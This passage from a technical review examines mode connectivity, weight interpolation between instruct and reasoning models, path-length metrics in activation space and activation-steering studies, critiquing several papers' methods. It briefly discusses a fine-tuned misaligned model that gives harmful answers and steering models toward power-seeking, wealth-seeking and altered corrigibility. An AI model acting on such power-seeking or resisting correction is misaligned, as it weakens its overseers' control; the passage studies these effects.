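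The loss on ordinary data also does not always reveal changes in behaviour along a path. On straight lines between the two MNLI groups, the ordinary loss had a peak but the loss on the misleading pairs did not. Juneja and colleagues then trained a low-loss chain connecting one classifier from each group. Along this chain, the ordinary loss was almost flat but the loss on the misleading pairs had peaks. The chain avoided the barrier in ordinary loss by passing through networks that relied on the shortcut.

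### When averaging weights averages activations

Invariance tests examine a network from outside. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, compared the activations inside a mixture with those of the two original networks. Give the same input to networks a and b and to their mixture (1 − t)a + tb, and call the activations at one layer z, z′ and zₜ. The networks have layerwise linear feature connectivity if, at every layer and for every t,

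c × zₜ = (1 − t)z + tz′

for some positive number c, which may depend on the layer and on t. Normally a straight line in parameter space becomes a curve in activation space. Here it stays straight apart from changes in scale, so averaging the weights also averages the activations. The line joins two networks' responses to one input, not one network's responses to two inputs.

Two conditions together guarantee this property. To see where they come from, suppose that the mixture's activations at one layer are already the right average, and let W and W′ be the two networks' next weight matrices. Applying the mixed matrix gives

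(1 − t)Wz + tW′z′ − t(1 − t)(W − W′)(z − z′)

The first two terms are the required average, and the third is an error. The first condition, commutativity, is that the error is zero:

Wz + W′z′ = Wz′ + W′z

In words, the sum does not change if the two networks swap activations before applying their next weights. The second condition, weak additivity, is that applying the non-linear function to the average gives the same result as applying it first and then averaging. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, this holds for every t only if no neuron receives a positive number in one network and a negative number in the other. The proof by Lubana and colleagues requires almost the same agreement between active neurons. Both networks start from the same input, so if the two conditions hold at every layer, the property passes from each layer to the next with c = 1.

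In practice, the conditions hold only approximately. Zhou and colleagues tested pairs of image classifiers that were linearly connected, either because they had split from one training run or because neuron matching had aligned them. In nearly every layer, the mixture's activations pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the two networks' activations, and c was usually close to 1, even though the two networks' activations clearly differed. Independently trained networks did not have this property without matching.

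The error term may also explain why neuron matching works. Matching by weights makes W − W′ smaller, and matching by activations makes z − z′ smaller. Neither difference has to reach zero for their product to be small. Zhou and colleagues found sizeable differences in both weights and activations, but their product was negligible. The activations therefore differ mostly in directions that W − W′ maps close to zero.

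At the output layer, the property limits the error of the mixtures. If both networks give the right answer the highest score, so does any weighted average of their scores. A mixture can therefore be wrong only on inputs where at least one of the networks is wrong. If each network is wrong on at most 5 per cent of inputs, no mixture is wrong on more than 10 per cent.

This property is closer to evidence of shared computation than a low barrier is. For networks that have it, Zhou and colleagues could feed the output of one network's lower layers into the other's upper layers without training an adapter between them. But the property does not show that the networks use the same mechanism, because the two-weight network with inputs x₁ and x₂ has it exactly, although its two versions rely on different inputs.

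The definition also leaves a gap by allowing a scaling factor, c. The very wide four-layer networks that Ito and colleagues averaged without matching roughly meet the definition at the output layer with c = 8, but commutativity fails in them because the two networks' computations barely interact. A value of c close to 1 is therefore an important part of the evidence.

### From an instruct model to a reasoning model

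The image networks and the BERT classifiers each had one narrow task, so their behaviour was little more than a choice of label. Related language models can differ much more broadly without a high barrier between them. The earlier tests on Qwen, Mistral and Llama found low barriers after post-training, which changes how a model responds to almost any request.

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* measures behaviour at points on such a line, from an instruct model, which answers directly, to a reasoning model, which first writes out a long chain of reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems for two pairs of models. The first pair is the instruct and reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B, and the second runs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table also gives a percentage that the paper labels "Think", apparently the share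 of answers containing an explicit reasoning passage.

| Weight on reasoning model | Accuracy, first pair | "Think", first pair | Accuracy, second pair | "Think", second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 0% | 34.6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 64% | 57.6% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 100% | 66.2% | 79% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 100% | 67.3% | 100% |

Accuracy changes gradually along the line. In the first pair, the mixture at 0.7 was slightly more accurate than the reasoning model and used 27 per cent fewer tokens. The form of the answer changes much faster. In the same pair, the "Think" percentage stayed at zero up to 0.3 and reached 100 by 0.7. Only one mixture between those points was measured, so it is unclear how sharp the switch is.

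A gradual change in the average can hide abrupt changes on individual problems. A mixture's probabilities vary continuously with its weights, but a small shift in probability can change the first few tokens of an answer, and the rest of the text depends on them. If problems switch at different points, the average over many of them will rise smoothly. The results on separate problem sets fit this explanation. Halfway along the second pair's line, the "Think" percentage was 71 on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and zero on problems from AIME, a difficult competition. At 0.7 of the way along, it was 99 on GSM8K and 50 on the 2024 AIME problems.

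The researchers describe the effect of mixing as smooth and monotonic, meaning that more weight on the reasoning model always gives more accuracy and longer answers. This fairly describes the first pair's averages up to a weight of 0.7, but not every result. On the 2024 AIME problems, the second pair's accuracy went from 20 per cent to 23, back to 20, and then to 37 and 43. The mixture at 0.7 also produced longer answers on these problems than the reasoning model did.

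The researchers also recorded activations at the marker that opens a reasoning passage, for 50 problems and a range of mixtures. Position along the direction in which the activations varied most had a correlation of 0.974 with the reasoning model's weight in the mixture. This would be expected if averaging weights roughly averages activations, but it is a weaker result than Zhou and colleagues' because a curved path can also advance steadily in one direction.

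The researchers infer that these pairs are linearly connected indirectly, using the cosine similarity between the two models' weights, which is above 0.99 in every layer. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 are still separated by 14 per cent of that length, and the loss could rise between them if it curves sharply enough. The accuracy figures are better evidence, since none of the three mixtures in either pair has a lower average accuracy than the instruct model.

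The distinction between loss and behaviour also matters on the line between a model and a copy that narrow fine-tuning has made misaligned, so that it gives harmful answers on unrelated topics. As with other briefly fine-tuned copies, there is probably little or no barrier on ordinary text, so the loss would not show where on the line the harmful answers begin. To find that point, a researcher would have to score the answers at closely spaced values of t, separately for each kind of prompt.

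## How the length of a path is defined

The detour ratios that Garipov and colleagues measured, from 1.30 to 3.48, compare lengths in ordinary distance. This counts a step through parameter space by its size alone, regardless of its effect on the network. Researchers can instead count a step by how much it changes the network's outputs, or count it as longer in regions the network rarely visits. A path that is long under one of these rules, called metrics, can be short under another.

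### The length integral

To measure a curve, one can cut it into short steps and add up their lengths. As the steps shrink, the sum becomes an integral. Wurgaft and colleagues write the length of a path π as

L(π) = ∫₀¹ √( π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t) ) dt

- t runs from 0 at the start of the path to 1 at its end, and π(t) is the point at t.
- π′(t) is the velocity, a vector that gives the direction and speed of movement as t increases.
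- G(π(t)) is the metric at that point, a square matrix with one row and one column for each dimension of the space.
- The raised T turns the velocity from a column into a row, so the product under the root is a single number, the squared speed.

The square root gives the speed along the path, and integrating it gives the path's length, just as integrating a car's speed over time gives the distance it travels. For example, if G is a two-by-two matrix with 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a one-unit step has length 1 along the first axis and √9 = 3 along the second.

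A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under a given metric. There is rarely a formula for it, so researchers search for it numerically. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) places about 50 points on a path between two activations, fixes the ends and moves the other points to reduce the total length. Other programs, including the one in *Curveball Steering* (2026), minimise the sum of the squared step lengths, called the energy of the path. Steps of 5 and 5 have the same total length as steps of 1 and 9, but their energy is 50 instead of 82, so minimising energy also spaces the points evenly. *Learning Lineage-guided Geodesics with Finsler Geometry* (2026) notes that the constant-speed paths of least energy are also those of least length, so the result is still a shortest path.

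### Three metrics for activation space

Wurgaft and colleagues define three metrics on activation space. In the table, h is an activation and I is the identity matrix.

| Metric | G(h) | What makes a step long |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | I | Its size |
| Density | I / (αe^(−E(h)) + β) | Its size, and a lack of natural activations nearby |
| Pullback | JᵀgJ + εI | The change it causes in the output distribution |

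The flat metric gives ordinary distance, and its geodesics are straight lines.

In the density metric, E(h) is low where natural activations are common and high where they are rare, so e^(−E(h)) acts as a measure of their density near h. The positive constants α and β set how much longer a step becomes in an empty region. Suppose that all natural activations lie on a semicircle of radius 1, and that e^(−E(h)) is 1 on the semicircle and 0 everywhere else. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, the semicircle has length 3.1 and the straight line between its ends has length 20, so the geodesic follows the curve. With β = 1, the lengths are 2.2 and 2.0, and the straight line is shorter. The density metric therefore favours natural activations only if the constants make steps through empty regions long enough.

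Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer and measured length along it by adding up Euclidean distances, so they did not have to choose these constants for their experiments.

### Distance between output distributions

The pullback metric requires a distance between output distributions. Wurgaft and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities:

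d(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50 per cent each, and after a change gives them 90 and 10 per cent. The square roots of these probabilities are both 0.707 before the change, and 0.949 and 0.316 after it. They differ by 0.242 and 0.391, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.211. The distance between the two distributions is the square root of half that sum, which is 0.325. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

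Taking square roots gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. A shift from 50 to 51 per cent "yes" covers a distance of 0.007. A shift from 99 to 100 per cent covers 0.071, ten times as much, because the probability of "no" falls from 1 per cent to zero.

The length of a path through output distributions can be greater than the distance between its ends. With two outcomes, the square roots of their probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a quarter circle, since the probabilities add up to one. The Hellinger distance is based on the straight line between two such points, but the model's outputs stay on the arc. From 100% "yes" to 100% "no", the distance is 1 and the shortest path is about 1.11. A path that doubles back can be much longer. Oozeer and colleagues measured an output length of 8.1 for steering along a curve fitted through 91 ages.

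### Pulling the distance back through the network

Measuring a step in activation space by its effect on the outputs requires the Jacobian, J, a table of the rates at which each output changes as each entry of the activation increases. J has one row for each output and one column for each entry. Multiplying J by a small step gives the resulting change in the outputs, and the matrix g in the formula measures the size of that change.

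For the weekday questions, the Jacobian has eight rows, for the seven days and "other", and 4,096 columns. The eight probabilities always add up to one, so they can change in at most seven independent ways. At least 4,089 independent directions in activation space therefore have no immediate effect on the outputs, and JᵀgJ gives a step in any of them a length of zero. This causes two problems. Different activations can be at distance zero from each other, and there is no single shortest path, because a path can move in these directions without getting longer.

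The added term εI solves both problems by giving every step at least a small length, even one that leaves the outputs unchanged. With ε = 0.0001, such a step of size 1 has length 0.01. Oozeer and colleagues argue that this term is part of the metric and not just a numerical convenience, because it determines the path's route through the thousands of directions that do not affect the outputs.

Unlike the density metric, the pullback metric does not make a path longer just because it leaves the region of natural activations. A step into an empty region adds almost no length if the outputs stay the same. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* confuses the two metrics in its glossary. It describes steps away from the natural activations as long under a pullback metric, but also says that the map compresses those directions, which would make the steps short. The two metrics may still lead to similar paths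 in a real model, but the definitions do not guarantee it.

Computing the Jacobian of a language model at every point of a path is slow. Oozeer and colleagues computed it for the weekday questions by differentiating through roughly the last three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which took about three minutes of GPU time per pair of days. They also trained a small encoder network to turn activations into points whose ordinary distances match the Hellinger distances between outputs. Pulling distance back through the encoder took about 30 seconds per pair, and the resulting paths differed from the exact ones by an average of 0.2 per cent of the distance between the paths' endpoints. They did not make this comparison on tasks with more possible answers.

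Pullback metrics differ in which distance they pull back. *Curveball Steering* pulls back flat distance through decoders, networks that expand a point in a low-dimensional space into a full vector, so its path lengths do not measure changes in the model's answers. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) puts a pullback metric on the inputs of an image classifier. To measure how much each pixel contributes to the classifier's score, it adds up the contributions along a path from a blank image to the real one. A path has length zero under this metric wherever the score is constant, so the geodesic avoids regions where the score changes steeply.

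### One curve with two lengths

The same construction works in parameter space. For an input of 1, the earlier two-weight network returns w₁w₂, and its Jacobian is the single row (w₂, w₁). At the point (4, 0.25), the Jacobian is (0.25, 4), so the output is sixteen times as sensitive to the second weight as to the first. Lowering the first weight by 0.04 and raising the second by 0.0025 changes the output by −0.01 + 0.01 = 0 to first order, so this small step approximately follows the curve w₁w₂ = 1.

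The table compares two paths from (4, 0.25) to (0.25, 4), without the added term ε.

| Path | Length in weights | Length in outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Curve w₁w₂ = 1 | 6.30 | 0 |
| Straight line | 5.30 | 7.03 |

The curve is longer than the straight line in weight space, but its length in output space is zero because every network on it gives the same output. On the straight line, the output rises from 1 to about 4.5 and falls back to 1. The straight line is therefore the geodesic under the flat metric, and the curve is a geodesic under the pullback metric. With ε = 0.01, the curve's length under the pullback metric is 0.63.

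*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) extends the first result to a class of shallow networks. Except at certain degenerate weight settings, a step has length zero exactly when it follows one of the network's symmetries. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) calls such a rule for measuring length a pseudo-metric, because it can give zero length to a real change of weights. The paper defines the rule on a fixed set of unlabelled inputs, so a path can have length zero even if the networks on it disagree about other inputs.

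Two networks that compute the same function can also be far apart under the pullback metric. For example, on any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), the output has to fall from 1 to 0 and rise back to 1, so the path's output length is at least 2.

### Geodesic mode connectivity

*Sparsifying networks by traversing Geodesics* (2020) used a pullback metric on weights to look for paths that remove most of a network's weights while changing its function as little as possible. In *Geodesic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Tan, Long and colleagues applied the idea to two independently trained networks. They hypothesised that the shortest path between such networks, measured by how much the output distribution changes along it, also has low loss.

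They used the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures a change of weights by the change in the probabilities that the network gives to each class, averaged over the images. For very small steps, it gives the same lengths as the Hellinger distance apart from a constant factor of √8. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train two networks from different random seeds and reorder the second one's neurons by weight matching.
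2. Place 25 networks at even intervals on the straight line between them, including the two originals.
3. Run training images through all 25 and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the outputs of each pair of neighbours. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ from their average, and for very small steps its square root equals the Hellinger distance.
4. Add up the 24 divergences and use stochastic gradient descent to change the weights of the 23 networks in the middle so that the sum falls.

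The sum contains divergences, not their square roots, so the algorithm minimises the energy of the path. It never uses the images' labels.

Tan and colleagues tested this on one pair of ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks were four times the usual width, but the paper calls them narrow because neuron matching had needed much wider networks to remove the barrier. Even after matching, the loss on both training and test images rose sharply along the straight line between the two networks. After the optimisation, the loss was low everywhere on the path. The path had become longer in weights and shorter in output distributions, as in the two-weight example.

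A short path in outputs should have low loss, because high loss partway would make the path longer. Suppose both trained networks give the right class of an image a probability of 98 per cent, and a network between them gives it only 10 per cent. Even with all the wrong classes lumped together, the outputs for that image must move a Hellinger distance of 0.74 and then back, about 1.5 in total. So when two networks already agree on most training images, a sufficiently short path between them must have low loss on those images. This argument does not guarantee that gradient descent can find such a path, but the experiment shows that it can.

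The argument also depends on the networks at the ends of the path. The algorithm uses no labels, so it keeps the outputs close to those of the two original networks, whether or not those outputs are correct. If both networks made the same mistakes, a short path between them would preserve those mistakes.

One pair of networks is little evidence for a hypothesis about all geodesics between trained networks. The search may also have stopped at a short path that is not the shortest. It compares only neighbouring networks, so a rise in loss between two of them would not affect the sum. The path has 23 adjustable networks, which give it far more freedom than a curve with one bend. Tan and colleagues left a comparison with the curves of Garipov and colleagues to future work.

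### Other uses of geodesics between networks

*Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* uses similar vocabulary but does not test the hypothesis. It defines a geodesic as the path of least flat length among those that stay at zero loss, so outputs determine which paths are allowed but not how long they are. For a class of networks with one hidden layer, the paper proves that the detour ratio of such a path between two randomly drawn solutions usually stays below an upper bound that does not depend on width. If a fixed share of the neurons is inactive in each solution, this bound falls towards 1 as the network widens. Trained networks in the paper's experiments also had only a few dominant neurons, which may explain why their ratios fell with width.

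*Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) uses a third definition. It first removes differences of scale and neuron order between two networks, which places their weights on spheres. It then measures the distance between the networks along the surface.

Researchers have since used the Fisher–Rao distance to merge models. Fisher merging, an established method, averages each weight across several models and gives more influence to the models whose outputs are more sensitive to that weight. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Frechet Averages* (2026) shows that this approximates an average under the Fisher–Rao distance, which is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the models. *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher--Rao Manifold* (2026) applies the same kind of average to language models but replaces the exact geodesics with arcs on a sphere. According to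 the paper, these arcs may depart from the true metric where the loss landscape is highly non-linear.

### Paths through the layers

In all the cases so far, a researcher chooses two points in one space and a route between them. A network also produces a point at each layer as it processes an input, and researchers can measure the path through these points. This path shows how the network transforms the input on the way to an answer. Its steps are layers instead of values of t, and it does not connect two behavioural modes.

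Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths Through the Space of Representations*, measured paths of this kind in ResNet and VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers could not subtract one layer's vector from another's when the layers differed in size, so they described each layer by a table of the similarities between its activations for 1,000 test images, and used the angle between two tables as the distance between layers. Each path therefore describes all 1,000 images together.

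The trained networks took roundabout paths from the pixels to the correct labels. For every 0.1 radians a step moved towards the labels, it moved about 0.3 radians sideways, so the step was roughly three times as long as the progress it made. Successive steps were mostly at right angles, and training brought the angles closer to 90 degrees instead of straightening the path. Lange and colleagues suggest that the networks may be inefficient, that the measured distances may not reflect how hard a computation is, or that a single layer may be unable to move straight towards the labels. They think the last explanation is at least partly true, because the space usually has more dimensions than a layer has weights.

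In a transformer, all layers share the residual stream, so a researcher can subtract one layer's output vector from the next layer's. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, did this in the language model Qwen3-4B for each word of several stories. They added up the Euclidean lengths of these steps and divided the total by the straight-line distance from the first layer's output to the last layer's. The ratio is large when later layers cancel what earlier ones added, but also when the layers add vectors in unrelated directions. For example, sixteen steps of equal length at right angles to one another give a ratio of 4.

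The ratio fell at the last word of a sentence and rose again afterwards. He and colleagues suggest that the layers transform a word more directly once the sentence is grammatically complete. Another possible explanation is that the vector for the last word includes the full stop, because their method averages the vectors of all the tokens in a word and any punctuation attached to it.

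## Ratios of path length to straight-line distance in activation space

Researchers also compute a ratio like the one He and colleagues computed across layers within a single layer. They take two activations, estimate the length of the shortest path between them that stays near natural activations, and divide it by the straight-line distance. They call this detour ratio the distortion ratio, the geodesic deviation ratio or the Geodesic–Euclidean Stretch. They usually interpret a value near 1 as a sign that the activations lie on a flat surface, and a larger value as a sign of curvature. This works for a curve whose shape is known, but with real activations the path must be estimated from a limited number of points, and the estimated ratio can be well above 1 even if the data are perfectly flat.

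### Seven weekdays on a circle

Suppose that a model's average activations for the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius r. Moving along the circle through an angle θ, in radians, covers a distance of rθ. The straight line between the same two points has length 2r sin(θ/2). The radius cancels, which leaves

detour ratio = (θ/2) / sin(θ/2)

Neighbouring days are a seventh of a circle apart, or about 0.90 radians. The table gives lengths for a radius of 1.

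| Days apart | Along the circle | Straight line | Detour ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 1.95 | 1.38 |

No two days of the week are more than three steps apart, because the path can go either way round the circle. On any circle, the highest ratio of path length to straight-line distance is π/2, or about 1.57, for two points opposite each other.

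The ratio depends heavily on which pairs a researcher measures. The average over all 21 pairs of days is 1.19, but a researcher who measured only neighbouring days would get 1.03 and might conclude that the days lie on a nearly straight line.

The activations for the days of the week in a real model may not form a circle. Despite its title, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) draws a smooth closed curve through the seven average activations and confirms that the shortest round trip through them visits the days in calendar order. This order is weak evidence of a circle, because the shortest round trip would also follow the calendar if the seven averages were almost equally far from one another, with calendar neighbours only slightly closer. In that case, going three days along the trip would cover nearly three times the straight-line distance, far more than is possible on a circle.

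### Shortest paths on a neighbour graph

When nobody knows the shape of the curve or surface, researchers can estimate the path from the activations themselves:

1. Record the activations for many inputs and treat each one as a point.
2. Join each point to its k nearest neighbours by straight edges.
3. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes in a network, to find the route with the smallest total length between two points.
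4. Divide that length by the straight-line distance between the same two points.

Each edge is short, so the route has to stay close to the data instead of cutting across empty space. The result depends on k, as the seven weekdays show:

| Neighbours per day | 1 day apart | 2 days apart | 3 days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

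If each day is connected to its two nearest neighbours, the route follows the sides of a heptagon and is slightly shorter than the arc of the circle. Connecting each day to all six others makes the shortest route between any two days a straight line, so the ratio is 1 and no longer reflects the curvature.

In *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations*, Zhao (2026) found the same dependence in real data, using sentence embeddings (vectors that summarise whole sentences) from four models. The sentences expressed states of mind ranging from despair to unity. The average ratio fell from about 2.4 with 10 neighbours per point to about 1.8 with 30.

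The average ratio is above 1 for almost any data, because a path between two points is never shorter than the straight line. The two lengths are equal only if the points share an edge or every intermediate point on the path lies on the line. Zhao interprets values above 1 as a sign of non-Euclidean structure, but flat data almost always produce them too.

A hypothetical square lattice, which Zhao does not test, shows how large the error can be. If each point has edges only to its four nearest neighbours, every route between opposite corners must follow rows and columns. The shortest such route is twice as long as one side of the square, while the diagonal is 1.41 times as long, so the ratio is 1.41. Making the lattice finer does not change this ratio. Adding edges to the four diagonal neighbours lowers it to 1 between opposite corners and to at most 1.08 between any two points.

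Noise can also raise the ratio. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, used neighbour graphs to compare brain regions and layers of image networks. They note that noise pushes points off the underlying surface and so adds small distances between points that belong together. For example, if noise shifts points spaced 1 apart on a straight line alternately 0.25 to the left and right, each step between neighbours becomes 1.12 long. To reduce the effect of noise, they set all distances below a chosen threshold to zero.

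Shortcuts can make the ratio too low. Lin and Kriegeskorte compared a figure-of-eight curve whose strands met in the middle with one whose strands just missed each other. The points were in nearly the same positions on both curves, but where the strands met, paths could cross from one to the other, which made the paths between many pairs of points shorter. A single edge that wrongly joins two distant parts of a surface would have the same effect.

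### Distances learned by autoencoders

*Curveball Steering* estimates path lengths with variational autoencoders instead of a graph. An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an activation into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder expands the code back into an activation. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Collect the activations at one layer for prompts about one concept.
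2. Train several autoencoders on them from different random starting weights.
3. At each point in the latent space, measure a small step by how far it moves the decoder's output, and average this measure over the decoders.
4. Encode two activations and place a chain of points between their codes. Move the points until the energy of the path stops falling, then add up the lengths of the steps.
5. Divide the total by the straight-line distance between the two codes.

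The fourth step measures length in activation space, but the fifth measures distance in latent space. The paper does not discuss this difference in units, which can produce a high ratio without any curvature. Suppose the activations lie on a flat plane and the decoder maps a flat latent space onto this plane, tripling every length. The shortest path between two codes is straight, but its measured length is three times the distance between them, so the ratio is 3 for every pair.

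Variation in the ratio is no better evidence of curvature. If the decoder triples lengths along one axis and keeps them the same along another, the ratio varies from 1 to 3 depending on the direction between the two codes, even though the plane is flat.

Real decoders probably stretch or shrink lengths in this way. Variational training penalises latent codes that depart from a standard bell curve, so the codes have roughly the same spread whether the activations are large or small, and the decoder has to set the scale. If every activation were ten times as large, the measured ratio would be roughly ten times as large. Dividing by the distance between the two decoded activations would remove this dependence on scale, because any flat decoder would then give a ratio of 1.

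The paper averages over several autoencoders, which it describes as having separate encoders and being trained independently. The same latent code may therefore stand for different activations in different autoencoders, and the paper describes no method for aligning the codes before averaging.

### What *Curveball Steering* found

The researchers measured the ratio for 500 random pairs of activations for each of four concepts: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown). Many ratios were well above 1, and their distribution differed between concepts. They conclude that activation space is not flat and that its shape depends on the concept. Because of the mismatch in units, the high ratios could be due to the decoder's scale, and the differences between distributions could be due to differences in scale between the concepts'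 activations. The paper reports no flat control for the language-model data.

The paper does test artificial data of known shape. The researchers placed two classes of points on patches of a sphere and mapped them into 512 dimensions. They varied the curvature κ from 0.1 to 20, with a sphere radius of 10/κ (from 100 down to 0.5). The ratio rose with the curvature. The nearly flat patches at the low end of this range are the closest the paper comes to a flat control, but the result does not establish what ratio the autoencoders would give on flat data with the scale and noise of a real model's activations.

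The researchers also used the spheres to compare steering along a straight line with a curved method. The curved method extends each activation with products of its entries, finds the main directions of variation in this larger space, moves in a straight line there and converts the result back into an activation. It does not follow the paths that the autoencoders find. Below a curvature of about 2, both methods did equally well. Above about 8, straight steering pushed points far off the sphere. Across all combinations of curvature and steering strength, the curved method came about as close to the target class as straight steering, or closer, in 72.9 per cent of cases.

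The spheres in this test shrank as their curvature rose, so a step of fixed size was 200 times as large relative to the most curved sphere as to the flattest. Some of the damage from straight steering could therefore come from steps that were too big rather than from curvature.

The table gives the steering results for two small language models. For the behaviours, it shows the largest percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the answer that displays the behaviour. For the other traits, it shows the increase in a score out of 100 given by a language model judge.

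| Concept | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
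| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The curved method had a larger effect than straight steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons, a smaller effect in five, and the same effect in one. It did best on the multiple-choice behaviours. For humour and rudeness in Llama, straight steering was far more effective, so the paper's claim that the curved method consistently does better is too strong.

These results provide little evidence about whether the detour ratio predicts when curved steering helps. The ratios cover only the four behaviours, and the paper breaks them down by concept, not by model. A single set of ratios for corrigibility could not explain why the curved method was 4 points worse than the straight one in Llama but 91 points better in Phi.

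### Distances between personas

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) used a neighbour graph on a much larger scale. They wrote prompts for about 2,000 personas, of which 1,500 were ordinary characters such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician" and 500 came from literature. They gave each prompt to three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights and asked 40 questions about how the persona would act in everyday situations. For each persona, they averaged the residual-stream activations at the end of the model's answers and subtracted the average without a persona.

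The 2,000 averages varied in about 15 to 23 independent directions, depending on the model. Xu and colleagues joined each persona to five times that many neighbours, or roughly 80 to 115. They measured each edge relative to how widely the nearby personas spread in the same direction, rather than by plain distance. If the neighbours typically lie 0.1 away in some direction, an edge that spans 0.1 in that direction has length 1.

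The straight-line distance in the ratio, by contrast, is the ordinary distance between activations, so the units again do not match. The paper does not mention this. Multiplying every activation by ten would leave the path length practically unchanged, because the spread of the neighbours would grow by the same factor, but it would make the straight-line distance ten times as long and reduce the ratio to a tenth. A ratio of 1 therefore has no special meaning unless the researchers first put the two lengths on a common scale. The paper does not describe such a step, but most of the reported ratios are close enough to 1 that the researchers may have taken it.

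A common scale would not solve the whole problem, because the spread of neighbours varies from place to place. If points on a straight line are 1 apart in one stretch and 0.1 apart in another, and each point has one neighbour on either side, then a step of size 1 has length 1 in the first stretch and 10 in the second. The ratio therefore changes tenfold even though the path is straight. This rule also makes steps longer where points are crowded, whereas the density metric described earlier makes them longer where points are sparse.

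### Which distance predicts behaviour

A distance between personas can be useful even if its ratio to the straight-line distance gives little information about curvature. To test this, Xu and colleagues had the models answer 150 further questions in character and measured how similarly each pair of personas behaved. They assembled 10,000 triplets, each with a reference persona, one that behaved much like it and one that behaved very differently. A distance measure gets a triplet right if it places the similar persona closer to the reference. Guessing would get half of them right. Human raters agreed with the labels on 86 per cent of a sample of 200 triplets.

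| Distance | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line, each direction rescaled by its overall spread | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Graph with plain distances | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Graph with distances rescaled by local spread | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The graph with local rescaling had the highest accuracy in all three models, 5 to 6 percentage points above the straight line. It was also the most accurate on multiple-choice questions alone, where the measure of behaviour involves no vectors. However, even the best distance measure got about a third of the triplets wrong, although the dissimilar persona was at least three times as far from the reference persona in behaviour as the similar one.

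It is less clear how much of the gain comes from following a path. In a separate test on Llama, replacing the locally rescaled distances with plain ones lowered accuracy to 63.8 per cent. This is two points below the table's figure for a graph with plain distances, and slightly below the figure for rescaled straight lines. The paper does not explain why the two results for plain-distance graphs differ, but the graphs may have used different numbers of neighbours.

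Xu and colleagues also sorted pairs of personas into quarters by their detour ratio. These are the results for Llama:

| Detour ratio | Straight line | Locally rescaled graph | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 63.8% | 65.2% | 1.4 |
| Second quarter | 62.5% | 66.3% | 3.8 |
| Third quarter | 61.3% | 68.8% | 7.5 |
| Highest quarter | 58.9% | 70.6% | 11.7 |

The other two models showed almost the same pattern. The ratio therefore identifies the pairs for which the choice of distance matters. Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to curvature, but flat data could produce a similar one if some directions mattered more for behaviour than expected from their size. Rescaling those directions would raise both the ratio and the accuracy. Separating the two explanations would require results for rescaled straight lines in each quarter, which the paper does not give.

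### Steering between personas

Xu and colleagues also steered the models from one persona to another, either in a straight line or along a smoothed version of the shortest path on the graph. They recommend the curved path when the detour ratio is above 1.2, as it is for about 60 per cent of random pairs. But the steering results they cite in support cover only the quarter of pairs with the highest ratios, all above 1.5. They do not report scores for pairs just below and just above 1.2, so they give no evidence for that particular threshold.

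The table shows Llama results for 50 pairs in the highest quarter and 50 in the lowest. Coherence is the average similarity between a persona's answers over 20 turns of dialogue. Smoothness is the share of steps on which a personality trait moves towards its value in the target persona. Adherence measures how close points on the path are to observed personas.

| Pairs | Path | Coherence | Smoothness | Adherence |
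|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ratios | Straight | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Highest ratios | Curved | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Lowest ratios | Straight | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
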